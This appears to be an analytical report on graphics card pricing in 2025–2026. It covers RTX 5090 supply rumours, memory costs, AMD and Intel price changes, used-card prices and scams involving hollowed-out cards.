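In October, a rumour spread that Nvidia had decided to use the GB202 only in its more profitable products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production*, published on the 10th, traced it to a leaker known as hongxing2020. The leaker cited a notice from an unnamed factory and wrote that Nvidia would make no more RTX 5090s, including the "D" versions for China. According to the notice, a 24GB RTX 5080 would be the new top gaming card.

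MEGAsizeGPU, the leaker who had predicted a third-quarter launch for the RTX 50 Super cards, supported the claim and wrote that all future GB202 chips would go into RTX Pro cards. Tom's Hardware called the report unverified. Its sources were two anonymous people and a document from a factory that neither had named.

Over the following week, several retailers removed their RTX 5090 listings, and the card was missing from Nvidia's own store, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*. This made the rumour look more plausible, but a retailer might also remove a listing because it has no stock and no delivery date. Retailers had been running out since mid-September, almost a month before the rumour appeared.

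Tom's Hardware and other sites asked Nvidia for comment and received no answer. Jeff Fisher, the senior vice president in charge of Nvidia's GeForce business, did respond in an interview after the RTX Spark launch in Taipei, which the Taiwanese outlets 4Gamers and SJTV quoted. *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?* (Lilly, 2026) includes an English translation, in which Fisher acknowledged that supply was "somewhat constrained" but said the card "has certainly not been discontinued" and that Nvidia would continue to ship it.

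Lilly took this to mean that production was continuing too. In the quoted words, Fisher promised only shipments, and a company can ship cards from stock after it has stopped making them. But he also mentioned limited production capacity, which would be an odd explanation if production had ended. His exact wording is somewhat uncertain because the quote is translated.

Fisher is a better source than the leakers because he runs the business and spoke under his own name. But he had a reason to reassure customers and board partners. He also gave no figures, so Nvidia could have cut production severely without making his statement false.

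Supply remained poor after his reply. TechRadar's *Can Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU get even more expensive?* quotes a laptop maker who in late October described a "combination of massive price increases and extremely limited supply". This is only indirect evidence about the desktop card, because the laptop RTX 5090 uses a smaller GPU and 24GB of memory. On 2 November, TechSpot still described RTX 5090 supplies as severely constrained.

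The return of 21 models to Newegg two weeks later is the best evidence against a complete stop. If Nvidia had sent its last GB202 chips to board partners, we would expect the remaining stock to shrink and become more expensive, but more cards appeared and the lowest price fell. Those cards might still have come from chips that Nvidia had delivered before October, and 21 models could mean only a small number of cards.

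According to the factory notice, a 24GB RTX 5080 would also replace the RTX 5090 at the top of the range. That may have been the plan when the notice was written, but Nvidia had reportedly dropped the card by 11 November. A reduced supply of RTX 5090s, with most GB202 chips going to professional cards, would fit both Fisher's statement and the prices better than a permanent halt.

### How much of the price is memory?

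Reported chip prices suggest that the rise in GDDR7 prices doesn't account for much of the RTX 5090's extra cost, even though the card has a lot of memory.

TechSpot estimated in November 2025 that 32GB of GDDR7 cost about $100. At the July chip price, the same amount cost $320. The extra $220 would add $550 to the RTX 5090's price at the 60% margin that TechSpot assumed for Nvidia.

| Date | Price above MSRP | Share explained by extra memory cost ($220) | Share including Nvidia's margin ($550) |
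|---|---|---|---|
| July | $1,981 | 11% | 28% |
| August | $2,901 | 8% | 19% |
| October | $7,401 | 3% | 7% |
| Mid-November | $4,600 | 5% | 12% |

Memory prices probably rose after July, so the figures for the autumn may be too low. If GDDR7 rose by the 40% to 50% analysts had warned of for the third quarter, the card's memory would have cost $448 to $480 by October. With Nvidia's margin, the increase since November 2025 would add $870 to $950 to the card's price, which is still only about 12% or 13% of the gap between its October price and its MSRP.

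Nvidia reportedly raised its bundle prices by about $11 per gigabyte in July. If the same rate applied to the RTX 5090, the increase for its 32GB would be roughly $356, or 9% of the card's July price in the US. The card's average price across the ten countries rose by 20% in August, more than twice that percentage. For most of the cheaper RTX 50 cards, the price rise roughly matched the estimate based on bundle prices.

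The RTX 5090 was already $500 above MSRP in November 2025, before higher memory costs had reached most shops. Those costs added to its price, but the large majority of the increase must have come from scarcity, demand and the margins that sellers could charge as a result.

### Is it still a gaming card?

In August, TechSpot wrote that the RTX 5090 "isn't really a gaming GPU anymore" and compared its price to that of a workstation card. Nvidia still sells it under its gaming brand, and Fisher, who defended its future in October, runs that part of the company. The RTX 5090 also remains the fastest card for games.

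Its price, however, has become less tied to its gaming performance. The RTX 5090 cost twice as much as the RTX 5080 at launch, 2.5 times as much in November 2025, 3.2 times in August and 4.3 times in October. The difference in gaming performance between the two cards didn't change over that time, so it can't explain the growing price gap. AI demand is a plausible explanation, but when very few cards are available, a small number of wealthy gamers could also keep the price high. Nobody has published figures on how many buyers use the card mainly for AI.

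The distinction makes little practical difference to most gamers, who can't afford the RTX 5090 either way, but it does matter for price statistics. TechSpot's surveys give each model equal weight, however many people buy it, so one extreme price can distort the average. In August, the other thirteen cards in its US price list cost an average of 35% more than MSRP, or about 43% more with the RTX 5090 included. In October, the average US markup was 57.6% without the RTX 5090 and would have been around 80% with it.

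This is why TechSpot leaves the RTX 5090, the model whose price rose the most, out of many of its averages. The resulting lower figures are a better guide to the prices someone shopping for an ordinary gaming card would have faced.

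## How AMD and Intel responded

AMD had no card to match the RTX 5080 or RTX 5090, so it could gain little from the shortages at the top of Nvidia's range. Among less powerful cards, AMD had a large price advantage by the summer of 2026, mainly because Nvidia's prices had risen faster.

### Radeon prices up to August 2026

The table gives the lowest in-stock US prices from TechSpot's surveys.

| Card | MSRP | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 | Aug 2026 | Rise since Nov |
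|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RX 9060 XT 8GB | $299 | $275 | $330 | $350 | $360 | $360 | 31% |
| RX 9060 XT 16GB | $349 | $350 | $400 | $440 | $450 | $460 | 31% |
| RX 9070 (16GB) | $549 | $540 | $570 | $610 | $620 | $630 | 17% |
| RX 9070 XT (16GB) | $599 | $580 | $700 | $710 | $690 | $750 | 29% |

The November price of the RX 9070 XT may make the card's later price increase look larger than it was. TechSpot found one for $580, but other reports from that autumn put the card about $100 above MSRP, and the lowest US price Tom's Hardware has recorded for it is $599. If $580 was a brief offer, part of the rise to $700 by February reflected the end of that offer.

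Most other countries had smaller price increases at first. Across all ten countries, the prices of the RX 9070 and RX 9070 XT each rose by an average of 7% between November and February, though both cards became cheaper in Brazil. Prices for the four Radeon cards together rose by 10%, while prices for the Nvidia cards they compete with rose by 18%.

Prices then changed little until July, except at Asus. In May, Asus raised the price of the RX 9070 XT by up to 17.5% in its own US store, according to The FPS Review's *ASUS Quietly Raises Radeon RX 9070 XT Prices by Up to 17.5%*, and one version went from $849.99 to $989.99. Newegg and Amazon still had versions from ASRock and other board partners for $699 to $729.

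Radeon prices rose by an average of 11% between July and August, but the increase varied by card and country. TechSpot found that the 8GB RX 9060 XT rose the most of the four Radeon cards, by an average of 16%. Its price rose 40% in India and 25% in Poland but stayed the same in the US. The RX 9070 was still only 13% above local MSRP, and its 5% rise since February was the smallest of any card in the survey.

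### How the gap with Nvidia opened

At launch prices, the RTX 5070 Ti cost 25% more than the RX 9070 XT. By July it cost 42% more on average across the ten countries, according to TechSpot, and by August it cost 50% more.

| Month | RTX 5070 Ti over RX 9070 XT, US | Ten-country average |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 26% | 21% |
| February 2026 | 43% | 42% |
| April 2026 | 39% | 44% |
| July 2026 | 39% | 42% |
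| August 2026 | 40% | 50% |

The price gap between Nvidia's RTX 5070 Ti and AMD's card doubled in the three months to February, when supplies of the RTX 5070 Ti ran short and its price jumped. The gap has hardly changed in the US since then. The average gap was wider in August because of other countries, especially India, where the Nvidia card cost 76% more than AMD's.

The RX 9070 XT and RTX 5070 Ti are about equally fast, so almost all of the difference in their prices carries over to their cost per frame. TechSpot's *Cost Per Frame* (2026) calculates this figure by dividing a card's price by the frames it draws per second in games. At launch prices, the RX 9070 XT cost nearly 20% less per frame than the RTX 5070 Ti and 12% less than the RTX 5070. With the same performance figures and August's US prices, those gaps grow to about 28% and 24%.

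Buyers of cheaper cards faced similar choices. In August an RTX 5060 with 8GB of VRAM cost $450 in the US, only $10 less than an RX 9060 XT with 16GB. The RTX 5060 Ti 16GB cost $730, close to the price of the much faster RX 9070 XT.

AMD didn't have this advantage across its whole range until August. In July the 8GB versions of the RX 9060 XT and RTX 5060 Ti both cost $360 in the US, although the Radeon's MSRP is 21% lower. The two perform about equally, so TechSpot advised buyers to take the GeForce card for its better features. A month later the Radeon still cost $360, but the GeForce cost $500. The RTX 5070 and RX 9070, which have the same MSRP, also cost about the same on average in July. By August the Nvidia card cost $170 more in the US, although AMD hadn't cut the RX 9070's price.

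### Why Radeon prices rose less

TechSpot attributes the smaller price increases on Radeon cards to their use of GDDR6 rather than GDDR7 and to the difference between AMD's and Nvidia's margins. In August, AMD's three 16GB cards were $81 to $151 above MSRP in the US, while the RTX 5060 Ti 16GB and RTX 5070 Ti were both $301 above. Nvidia's increases were therefore two to four times as large as AMD's. The margins TechSpot had assumed would make them only a quarter larger, so the difference in margins is too small to explain much of the gap.

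The type of memory probably matters more. The average price of the RTX 5050, reportedly the only RTX 50 card with GDDR6, rose 14% between July and August (about 10% excluding India), the smallest increase in Nvidia's range. This is only rough evidence, because few gamers want the RTX 5050 and weak demand could also have held its price down.

AMD and Nvidia also differed in supply. In February, TechSpot inferred from Radeon's smaller price increases that AMD had not cut production as Nvidia had for the RTX 5070 Ti. Because the inference rests on those prices, it can't independently explain them, but later reports support it. TechSpot (2026) reported that three of the four Radeon cards among Amazon's best-selling graphics cards were in stock in early September, compared with one of the four GeForce cards. Radeons were still easier to find at the end of October, according to *AMD Radeon GPU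 Prices May Spike Again Next Month* (Funk, 2026).

Some of AMD's advantage was also probably temporary, because shops may still have been selling older stock. In August, TechSpot expected Radeon prices to keep rising for the rest of the year. It pointed to Sony's PlayStation 5, which has 16GB of GDDR6 and had risen in price by $150 since mid-2025, although the console's storage had also become more expensive.

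### AMD's price increases

Most information about AMD's price increases comes from leaks, many of them posted on Board Channels. In late 2025, PCMag's *Upgrade Now?* (2025) reported a prediction from the Taiwanese publication UDN that AMD's cards would cost at least 10% more in 2026. AMD had not announced an increase, but by February the prices of its cards had risen by 10% on average.

On 19 June, Khan (2026) reported in *AMD Reportedly Plots Another 10-15% RX 9000 Price Hike* that AMD was planning a further price increase while Nvidia kept its prices unchanged. By 1 July, AMD had told Asus, XFX and Sapphire to expect a 10% increase, according to Khan (2026) in *AMD Tells ASUS, XFX, And Sapphire To Brace For 10% Costlier Radeon*. The increase applied to AMD's bundles of GPU and memory.

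Westphal (2026), in *AMD Radeon*, expected gamers to notice the increase from the autumn, once shops had sold their older cards. On 1 August, Killian (2026), in *AMD Finally Caves To Memory Shortage With GPU Price Hikes*, reported that AMD had finalized a 10% increase. This was probably the increase Westphal had described, because both reports came from Board Channels. Shop prices rose sooner than Westphal had expected, by an average of 11% in August, close to the reported 10%.

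According to the leaked post in Killian's report, AMD expected Radeon prices to return to roughly their usual level relative to comparable GeForce cards. At launch, the RX 9070 XT cost 80% as much as the RTX 5070 Ti. At August's US prices, it would have had to rise from $750 to $840 to restore that ratio. If the post is accurate, AMD saw Nvidia's higher prices as room to raise its own rather than as a chance to win customers.

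AMD also raised its recommended retail prices in China. MPAK (2026), in *Видеокарты Radeon RX 9000 подорожают на 7-20%*, reported on 12 August that the new prices for the RX 9000 series were 7% to 20% above the original ones, with the largest increase for the RX 9070 XT. In September, TechRadar's *AMD may be planning a 'price adjustment' of its GPUs and CPUs* reported rumours of a further 10% increase, which would also apply to AMD's processors.

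AMD's October price increase is the best documented. Olšan's *Grafické karty Radeon co nevidět zdraží, AMD globálně zvedlo ceny* lists the new recommended prices in China.

| Card | VRAM | Increase | New price | Change | Increase per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RX 9060 XT 8GB | 8GB | 300 yuan | 3,390 yuan | +10% | 38 yuan |
| RX 9060 XT 16GB | 16GB | 600 yuan | 4,899 yuan | +14% | 38 yuan |
| RX 9070 GRE | 12GB | 400 yuan | 4,999 yuan | +9% | 33 yuan |
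| RX 9070 | 16GB | 700 yuan | 6,299 yuan | +12.5% | 44 yuan |
| RX 9070 XT | 16GB | none | 6,999 yuan | 0% | 0 yuan |

Apart from the RX 9070 XT's, AMD's price increases roughly follow the amount of VRAM, as Nvidia's did in July, but are about half as large per gigabyte. Nvidia reportedly added 75 yuan per gigabyte to the price of its bundles, before board partners and shops added their margins, while AMD's figures are for finished cards.

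Olšan wondered whether the unchanged price of the RX 9070 XT was a mistake in the leak or a temporary exception. AMD may instead have already raised the price enough in August, when that card had the largest increase. The RX 9070 XT now cost only 11% more than the RX 9070 in China. TechSpot had found it about 12% faster, so there was little reason to buy the RX 9070 there.

The third-quarter rise in memory prices can't explain the whole October increase. According to the leak that Funk relayed, GDDR6 prices rose by 8% to 10% that quarter. Memory is only part of a card's cost, so this would raise the card's price by a smaller percentage if AMD's margin stayed the same. AMD may have been catching up with earlier increases in memory prices. Olšan also mentions that TSMC had raised its chipmaking prices, and that packaging and shipping had probably become more expensive.

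According to the same leak, AMD would raise prices again as early as November. But AMD adjusts its prices once a quarter, according to the leak, so the November increase may have been the October one reaching board partners.

### How far Radeon had caught up by October

TechSpot's October survey found that Radeon prices were rising faster and catching up with GeForce prices. It also found that the RX 9070 series was holding up better than AMD's cheaper cards and that the gap in value with Nvidia was still huge.

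German prices follow the same pattern. The October figures below are the lower ends of price ranges from the magazine PC Games Hardware, as summarized by SecurityDog (2026) in *AMD soll Radeon-Preise für das vierte Quartal anheben*. The earlier figures come from TechSpot, so small differences between August and October don't mean much.

| Card | July | August | October, from | October price above local MSRP |
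|---|---|---|---|---|
| RX 9060 XT 16GB | €410 | €435 | €546 | 54% |
| RX 9070 | €580 | €630 | €670 | 20% |
| RX 9070 XT | €650 | €730 | €816 | 34% |

The three cards were on average 36% above local MSRP in October, compared with 9% in July. TechSpot put the average German markup that month at 45.3% for all makers' cards except the RTX 5090. The three Radeons' average markup was still below that, but the RX 9060 XT 16GB's had risen above it. SecurityDog published these prices on 12 October, too early for that month's increase to have had much effect.

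Nvidia's prices were also rising, so AMD's increases did little to close the price gap. In October, Olšan still found the RTX 5070 Ti up to 50% more expensive than the RX 9070 XT. For the price of the AMD card, a buyer could get only an RTX 5070 from Nvidia, which is slower and has 12GB of VRAM instead of 16GB.

### The cards AMD launched in 2026

AMD didn't release a new generation in 2026 either. It added two cards to its RX 9000 series during the year, the RX 9070 GRE and the RX 9050, and shops were still selling the series at the end of October. According to one rumour about the RTX 50 Super delay, AMD's next generation would arrive in 2027 at the earliest.

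The RX 9070 GRE went on sale in the US in June for $549, after about a year in China. Ars Technica's *AMD's Radeon RX 9070 GRE is a disappointing way to spend $549* (2026) criticized the card for offering less than the RX 9070, which AMD had launched at the same price a year earlier. The GRE has about 85% as many GPU cores and 12GB of VRAM instead of 16GB.

TechSpot was also critical in July, finding the GRE 17% slower than the RX 9070 but only 6% cheaper on average, and it told readers to avoid the card. Of the ten countries compared, only the Philippines had a discount large enough to make up for the lower performance.

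Tom's Guide's *I gamed for 250 hours on AMD Radeon RX 9070 GRE* was much more positive because it compared the card mainly with Nvidia's. In four games at 1440p, the GRE reached 90% to 98% of the RTX 5070's frame rate and beat the RTX 5060 Ti by 12% to 80%. However, in two of those games the GRE also beat the RX 9070 XT, a faster card with more memory, so Tom's Guide may not have tested every card under the same conditions.

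The GRE looked like better value as the prices of other cards rose. On 1 August Killian found it for $549, when the cheapest RX 9070 cost $640 and the cheapest RTX 5070 cost $630. It was 14% cheaper than the RX 9070, which nearly made up for its lower performance.

AMD could also earn more from a limited supply of GDDR6 during the memory shortage by selling the GRE. The card has the same price and amount of VRAM as the RTX 5070, so it brings in about $46 per gigabyte at MSRP, compared with $34 for the RX 9070 and $22 for the RX 9060 XT 16GB. For gamers, though, the GRE was slower than the RX 9070 at the same MSRP.

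The RX 9050 is at the low end of AMD's range. In August it cost more than Intel's Arc B570, which started at $260 in the US. TechSpot called the RX 9050 "diabolically bad".

### Intel's cards became harder to find

Before the shortage, Intel's Arc B580 was typically the best-value graphics card on the market, by TechSpot's measure of cost per frame. Both Arc cards then rose in price, though more slowly than most of Nvidia's. The table shows their lowest US prices.

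| Card | MSRP | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 | Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc B570 | $219 | $200 | $250 | $260 | $230 | $260 |
| Arc B580 | $249 | $250 | $300 | $290 | $310 | $310 |

The price of Intel's B580 rose 11% between November and February across all the countries where TechSpot could find the card, while the B570 became cheaper in about half of the countries where it was available. From February to August, the B570's price rose 22% and the B580's rose 14%. Both prices were still rising in TechSpot's October survey.

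Availability was the bigger problem. In April TechSpot found prices for Intel's B570 and B580 in all ten countries. By July it could find neither card in India or the Philippines, and in August the B570 was also missing from Australia. Even where the B570 was on sale, there were often only one or two listings. The B580 was easier to find but still scarcer than Nvidia's or AMD's cards.

Intel's cards offer a lot of memory for their price, which is a weakness when memory is scarce. The B580 has 12GB of VRAM, so at MSRP it sells for about $21 per gigabyte, less than the RX 9060 XT 16GB. That leaves Intel and its board partners little room to absorb higher costs, which may be one reason they supplied fewer cards. Low demand is another possible reason, but it is less consistent with scarce stock and rising prices.

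The lack of supply mattered because the B580 could otherwise have attracted many buyers with less than $400 to spend. In July it cost about as much as the RTX 5060 in many countries, although its MSRP is 17% lower. Then the RTX 5060 jumped to $450 in the US while the B580 stayed at $310, and by October even the slower RTX 5050 cost $420.

Intel didn't add a newer desktop card. The only Intel cards in TechSpot's October survey were still the B570 and B580, and both remained on sale. HotHardware reported that Intel launched its Arc G3 chips during the year, but these are for handheld gaming PCs.

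### Did AMD win Nvidia's customers?

AMD gained some sales. In early September a Gigabyte RX 9070 XT, at $749, was Amazon's best-selling graphics card, and AMD and Nvidia had the same number of cards in the top ten, according to TechSpot. At the German retailer Mindfactory, AMD made up almost 56% of the graphics cards sold in one week and Nvidia 40%.

Both figures have limits. Mindfactory often promotes AMD products, and AMD had outsold Nvidia there before. Amazon's list ranks individual versions of a card and doesn't show unit sales. TechSpot also suggested that some people bought a Radeon because they couldn't find the GeForce card they wanted. AMD could lose such customers once Nvidia's cards are back in stock.

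The memory shortage limited how much AMD could gain from Nvidia's pause. To win over Nvidia's customers, AMD would ideally have kept the RX 9070 XT near $599 and made plenty of them, but its memory costs were rising too. Its reported price increases suggest that it chose to protect or even improve its margins while staying cheaper than Nvidia. It also had no new generation to offer gamers who were waiting for something faster.

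A few months of strong sales would do little to change which GPUs most gamers own. In September, almost 73% of the PCs in the hardware survey by Steam, the largest PC games store, had an Nvidia GPU, and 18.6% had one from AMD.

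## The used-card market

The shortage also raised asking prices for used graphics cards. By August 2026, many sellers were asking as much for a used card as shops charged for a new one. The prices buyers actually paid are less certain, because most published figures for 2026 are asking prices.

### What used cards sold for

eBay shows completed sales as well as asking prices. Completed sales are the better measure of used-card prices, because overpriced cards stay listed while cheaper ones sell.

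The fullest set of sale prices predates the memory shortage. Tom's Hardware's *Should you buy a used graphics card?* averaged US eBay sales from 12 March to 11 April 2025. CraftRigs (2026), a website about running AI models on home PCs, gives 2026 price ranges for a few cards.

| Card | VRAM | Average sale, spring 2025 | Typical sale, March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24GB | $2,291 | $2,100–2,400 |
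| RTX 3090 | 24GB | $931 | $720–850 |
| RTX 3080 | 10GB | $424 | $280–350 |

On these figures, the RTX 4090 held its value over the year and the two older cards became cheaper. But cards were already expensive in spring 2025. The first RTX 50 cards were scarce, and Tom's Hardware found that the average price of a used RTX 4070 had risen from about $500 at the end of January to more than $600. The table therefore can't show how far used prices rose after November 2025, when new cards were cheapest.

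The 2026 figures are also rough. CraftRigs earns commission from its links, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. It said a used RTX 4090 cost 30% to 40% less than a new one at $2,755, but the real difference is 13% to 24%. In March, CraftRigs put a used RTX 4070 Ti Super at $550 to $650. That month, Smith (2026), writing for the same site, found that the cheapest used RTX 5070 Ti, a slightly faster card, cost about $899.

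Price estimates differ most for the RTX 3080. GPUDojo's *What the AI Boom Did to Used GPU Prices* (2026) put it at $689 in May, about twice the CraftRigs figure, but used live eBay listings. In April a new RX 9070, which is faster and has 16GB of VRAM, cost $610. Few buyers would have had reason to pay more than that for a 10GB card from 2020, so the CraftRigs figure is probably closer to actual sale prices.

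Only asking prices are available for the summer of 2026. BottleneckPC's *Used GPU Scams* (2026) lists the median asking prices of several cards on 18 August, which can be compared with the sale prices from spring 2025.

| Card | VRAM | Average sale, spring 2025 | Median asking price, August 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32GB | $4,038 | $5,000 | +24% |
| RTX 4090 | 24GB | $2,291 | $2,720 | +19% |
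| RTX 5080 | 16GB | $1,564 | $1,600 | +2% |
| RTX 4080 | 16GB | $1,178 | $908 | −23% |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16GB | $1,078 | $1,195 | +11% |
| RX 9070 XT | 16GB | $966 | $938 | −3% |
| RTX 5070 | 12GB | $816 | $800 | −2% |
| RX 7800 XT | 16GB | $597 | $560 | −6% |

The average difference is only 3%, and it would probably be lower if the August figures were sale prices. Used cards had become about as expensive as they were in the shortage of early 2025, and only the two with the most memory clearly cost more.

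Prices kept rising after that. TweakTown's *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay* (2026) reports that the RTX 5080 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX each rose by 27% in roughly the six weeks to 21 September. The RX 7900 XTX, a 24GB card from 2022, had sold for an average of $1,027 in spring 2025. The September figures may also be asking prices.

### Did used cards cost more than new ones?

BottleneckPC found that the median used asking price across 39 cards was about 108% of the price of the same card new. It estimates that used cards normally sell for around 70% of the new price.

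Some of that result comes from outdated prices for new cards. BottleneckPC listed the RTX 5070 and RTX 5080 at close to their July prices, which predate the August increase. For the five current cards in its table, the used price averages 121% of the site's own new-card prices but 109% of the new-card prices in TechSpot's August survey.

The 109% figure still compares a typical used card with the cheapest new one. Used prices for the four GeForce cards among those five were about 103% of the median new prices at Newegg. Buyers who searched for the cheapest used card could do somewhat better. In March, Smith found that buying an RTX 5070 Ti used saved $100, or 10%, though it still cost 20% more than the card's launch price.

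The usual discount on used cards had mostly disappeared for current models, though used cards were probably not more expensive than new ones in general. Some older cards were still cheaper used. A used RX 7800 XT cost 63% as much as a new one, partly because the few new ones left cost about $895, far more than the faster RX 9070.

### How a rise in new prices reaches used ones

A shortage of new cards can raise used prices in three ways: gamers switch to used cards, owners sell fewer of them, and AI users compete for the ones with a lot of VRAM.

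The clearest sign of gamers switching to used cards comes from RTX 5080 prices. The card's lowest new price in the US rose 24% between July and August and hardly moved in September. Its used price rose 27% in the six weeks to 21 September, so it seems to have followed the new price after a short delay. Rock Paper Shotgun (2026) had already noted in April that used cards were becoming more attractive to buyers, despite their own price increases.

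The second effect connects most directly to Nvidia's pause. Many gamers sell their old card when they buy a new one, so a new generation normally brings a wave of used cards onto the market. In December 2024, just before the RTX 50 launch, Tom's Hardware saw sales of used RTX 4070s on eBay reach as many as 60 a day, with some going for as little as $200. The site thought owners were selling to prepare for an upgrade.

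Nvidia launched neither a new generation nor the RTX 50 Super in 2026, so owners had less reason to upgrade and sell their old cards. We would expect fewer used cards and higher prices, but testing this would take a count of eBay listings or sales over the year, because prices alone can't separate a fall in supply from a rise in demand. High prices could also increase supply by encouraging owners to sell. In September, Peachey told readers in *Your old GPU could be worth more than you think* (2026) that the memory shortage could have made their old card valuable.

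The evidence for AI demand is better. In the August table, the cards with 24GB and 32GB are about 20% above their 2025 prices, while the six with less memory average 4% below. The RX 7900 XTX, whose price rose quickly in September, also has 24GB. Stewart (2026) cited AI demand to explain why the RTX 3090 still sold for more than $750 in March.

Old data-centre cards are a better test of whether AI users are paying for memory capacity, because gamers have little use for them. Nvidia's Tesla P40 has 24GB of memory and no video outputs. GPUDojo found it at $285 in May, up from an estimated $100 to $150 before 2022. The 16GB Tesla P100 was $148, down from an estimated $200 to $300 earlier. Only the card with more memory rose in price, as we would expect if AI users were paying for capacity, though the earlier prices are only estimates.

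However, AI demand can't be the whole explanation. The RTX 5080 has only 16GB of memory, yet its price rose as fast in September as the RX 7900 XTX's. If the CraftRigs figures are right, the RTX 3090 sold for less in March 2026 than a year earlier, despite its 24GB.

### Older models on sale as new

Nvidia's relaunch of the RTX 3060 12GB is the one documented case of an older gaming card coming back, and it may have helped keep that card's used price down. Used RTX 3060s sold for an average of $259 in spring 2025. In May 2026, GPUDojo put the used price at about $250, with listings from $236 to $350. Amazon had new ones for about $250, so buyers who check the new price have no reason to pay more for a used card.

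Nvidia no longer makes RTX 40 series cards, and many of the remaining listings come from third-party sellers, according to Digital Citizen's *GPU Prices Remain Under Pressure*. The article reports prices of $3,399 for the RTX 4090, more than twice its launch price, and $1,459 for the RTX 4080 Super, which launched at $999.

There is little public evidence on whether retailers expanded their trade-in programmes or sales of refurbished cards in 2026.

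### A used and a new card for about $550

In August, a gamer with about $550 could buy either a used RX 7800 XT, which AMD launched in 2023, or a new RX 9070 GRE. Multiplying Tom's Hardware's frames-per-dollar figures by the average sale prices gives about 89 frames per second for the RX 7800 XT and 111 for the RX 9070. TechSpot found the GRE 17% slower than the RX 9070.

| | Used RX 7800 XT | New RX 9070 GRE |
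|---|---|---|
| Price | about $560 (median asking price) | $549 |
| Speed compared with the RX 9070 | about 80% | about 83% |
| VRAM | 16GB | 12GB |
| Warranty | Whatever is left, if it covers a second owner | Full |

The two cards are about equally fast, allowing for the different games the two sites tested. The used card has 4GB more memory, which could keep it useful for longer, but it may be almost three years old, and the buyer takes on the risk of a fault.

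A new RX 9070 was a better option than either. The cheapest cost $630, $70 more than a used RX 7800 XT, and offered about 25% more speed, 16GB of VRAM and a full warranty. The RX 7800 XT would have to sell for about $505 to match its cost per frame, and for less to make up for the weaker warranty. The cheapest one for sale was about $460, so buyers could get a good deal, but not at the typical price.

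Tom's Hardware similarly advised most gamers in 2025 to buy new cards. At the time, a used RTX 4070 cost about as much as a new RTX 5070, which was 18% faster. *3 Disadvantages Of Buying A Used GPU* (Oliveto, 2026) still gave that advice in July 2026, even though new cards cost more by then.

Tom's Hardware considers used RTX 40 and RX 7000 series cards safer than the older RTX 30 and RX 6000 series, which may have been used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Ethereum mining could keep a card running day and night for months, but it stopped being worthwhile in 2022, before the newer cards came out. Rock Paper Shotgun adds a newer concern, that a previous owner may have worn out a card by running AI models on it.

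### Empty boxes and stripped cards

A thief can remove a graphics card's most valuable parts, the GPU and memory chips, without changing how the card looks from outside. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *German scammer dupes two different buyers into spending thousands* reported that one seller had taken about $5,000 for two hollow RTX 5090s. Dexter (2026) reported in *Снаружи — RTX 5090, внутри — пустота* that someone had desoldered the GPUs and memory chips before the sale. At July's chip prices, the memory on each card would have been worth about $320, so the GPU was probably the main target.

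Later that month, a Reddit user paid $4,193 for a used Asus RTX 5090 from a third-party seller on Amazon. The card arrived without its GPU or circuit board, according to TweakTown's *Redditor buys RTX 5090 for around $4,000 from Amazon* (2026). BottleneckPC describes a similar case from the summer, in which an RTX 4080 bought for $200 still had its cooler, thermal pads and backplate but no GPU or VRAM.

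Other sellers replace the missing parts with fakes. In June, *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* (Nasir, 2026) described a card with no working memory and a plastic imitation of the GPU marked with a 2030 production date. TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* (2026) identifies the buyer as Brother Zhang, a well-known Chinese hardware dealer. Scammers also target people who buy broken cards to repair. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* reports that a Russian repair specialist found a realistic fake GPU and swapped memory on one such card.

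In the simplest frauds, the buyer receives no graphics card. On 4 August a buyer in Russia paid about 90,000 rubles ($1,125) for an RTX 5070 Ti and found a two-litre bottle of water in the sealed box, according to BottleneckPC. TechSpot's *Amazon seller sends $1,400 RTX 5080 customer a cheap "gift"* (2026) describes a buyer who received a cheap present and instructions claiming that the card was still on its way.

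A very low price is a warning sign, but a normal price doesn't guarantee that a sale is legitimate. The $222 RTX 4090 cost about a tenth of the card's usual price. The RTX 5080 that never arrived cost only about 10% less than the cheapest new one in TechSpot's August survey, a discount few buyers would find suspicious.

These cases don't prove that fraud became more common, since nobody has published a count and websites are more likely to report scams involving expensive cards. But higher prices made each successful scam more profitable. In November, *Here's what to look for so you don't get scammed* (Peachey, 2026) warned about tricks with tracking numbers as well as missing memory.

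BottleneckPC recommends asking the seller for a screenshot from their own PC of GPU-Z, a free program that identifies a card's GPU and memory. A stripped card can't produce one, though a dishonest seller could use a different card. Paying through a site that offers refunds is more important. The Russian buyer had evidence for his complaint because he started filming before he touched the package. Tom's Hardware also advises testing a used card as soon as it arrives, while a refund is still possible.

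Refund rules put honest sellers at risk. Tom's Hardware warns that eBay usually sides with the buyer and describes a seller who lost money when a buyer claimed the product was not as advertised. It recommends cancelling orders for expensive cards from new accounts and from buyers who ask to change the delivery address.

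## What PC gamers and builders did

Polls and forum discussions from 2026 suggest that many gamers who already owned a decent card kept it rather than pay for a new or used one. Even so, manufacturers shipped about as many graphics cards in the middle of the year as in the same months of 2025.

### Who gamers blamed

In early 2026, readers discussing TechSpot's *Absurd GPU Pricing Update* (2026) mostly blamed high prices on AI demand, US tariffs and other gamers. One argued that gamers who bought at any price for fear of missing out were encouraging higher prices. Another blamed tariffs, but someone replied that prices had risen in every country. Readers also criticized Nvidia, but mainly over older issues such as melting power connectors and the launch price of the RTX 3080 Ti.

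The summer price rises brought more anger at Nvidia. In the comments on TechSpot's *Graphics Card Prices Are Rising Fast (Again)*, one reader wrote that the company had spent years training gamers to accept cards at $1,000, then $1,500 and $2,000, and was now making the mid-range feel expensive too. Another complained that Nvidia would rather buy $60 billion of other companies' shares than spend a penny on gaming GPUs. A third called this fear-mongering, arguing that Nvidia and AMD were both still making and supporting gaming cards.

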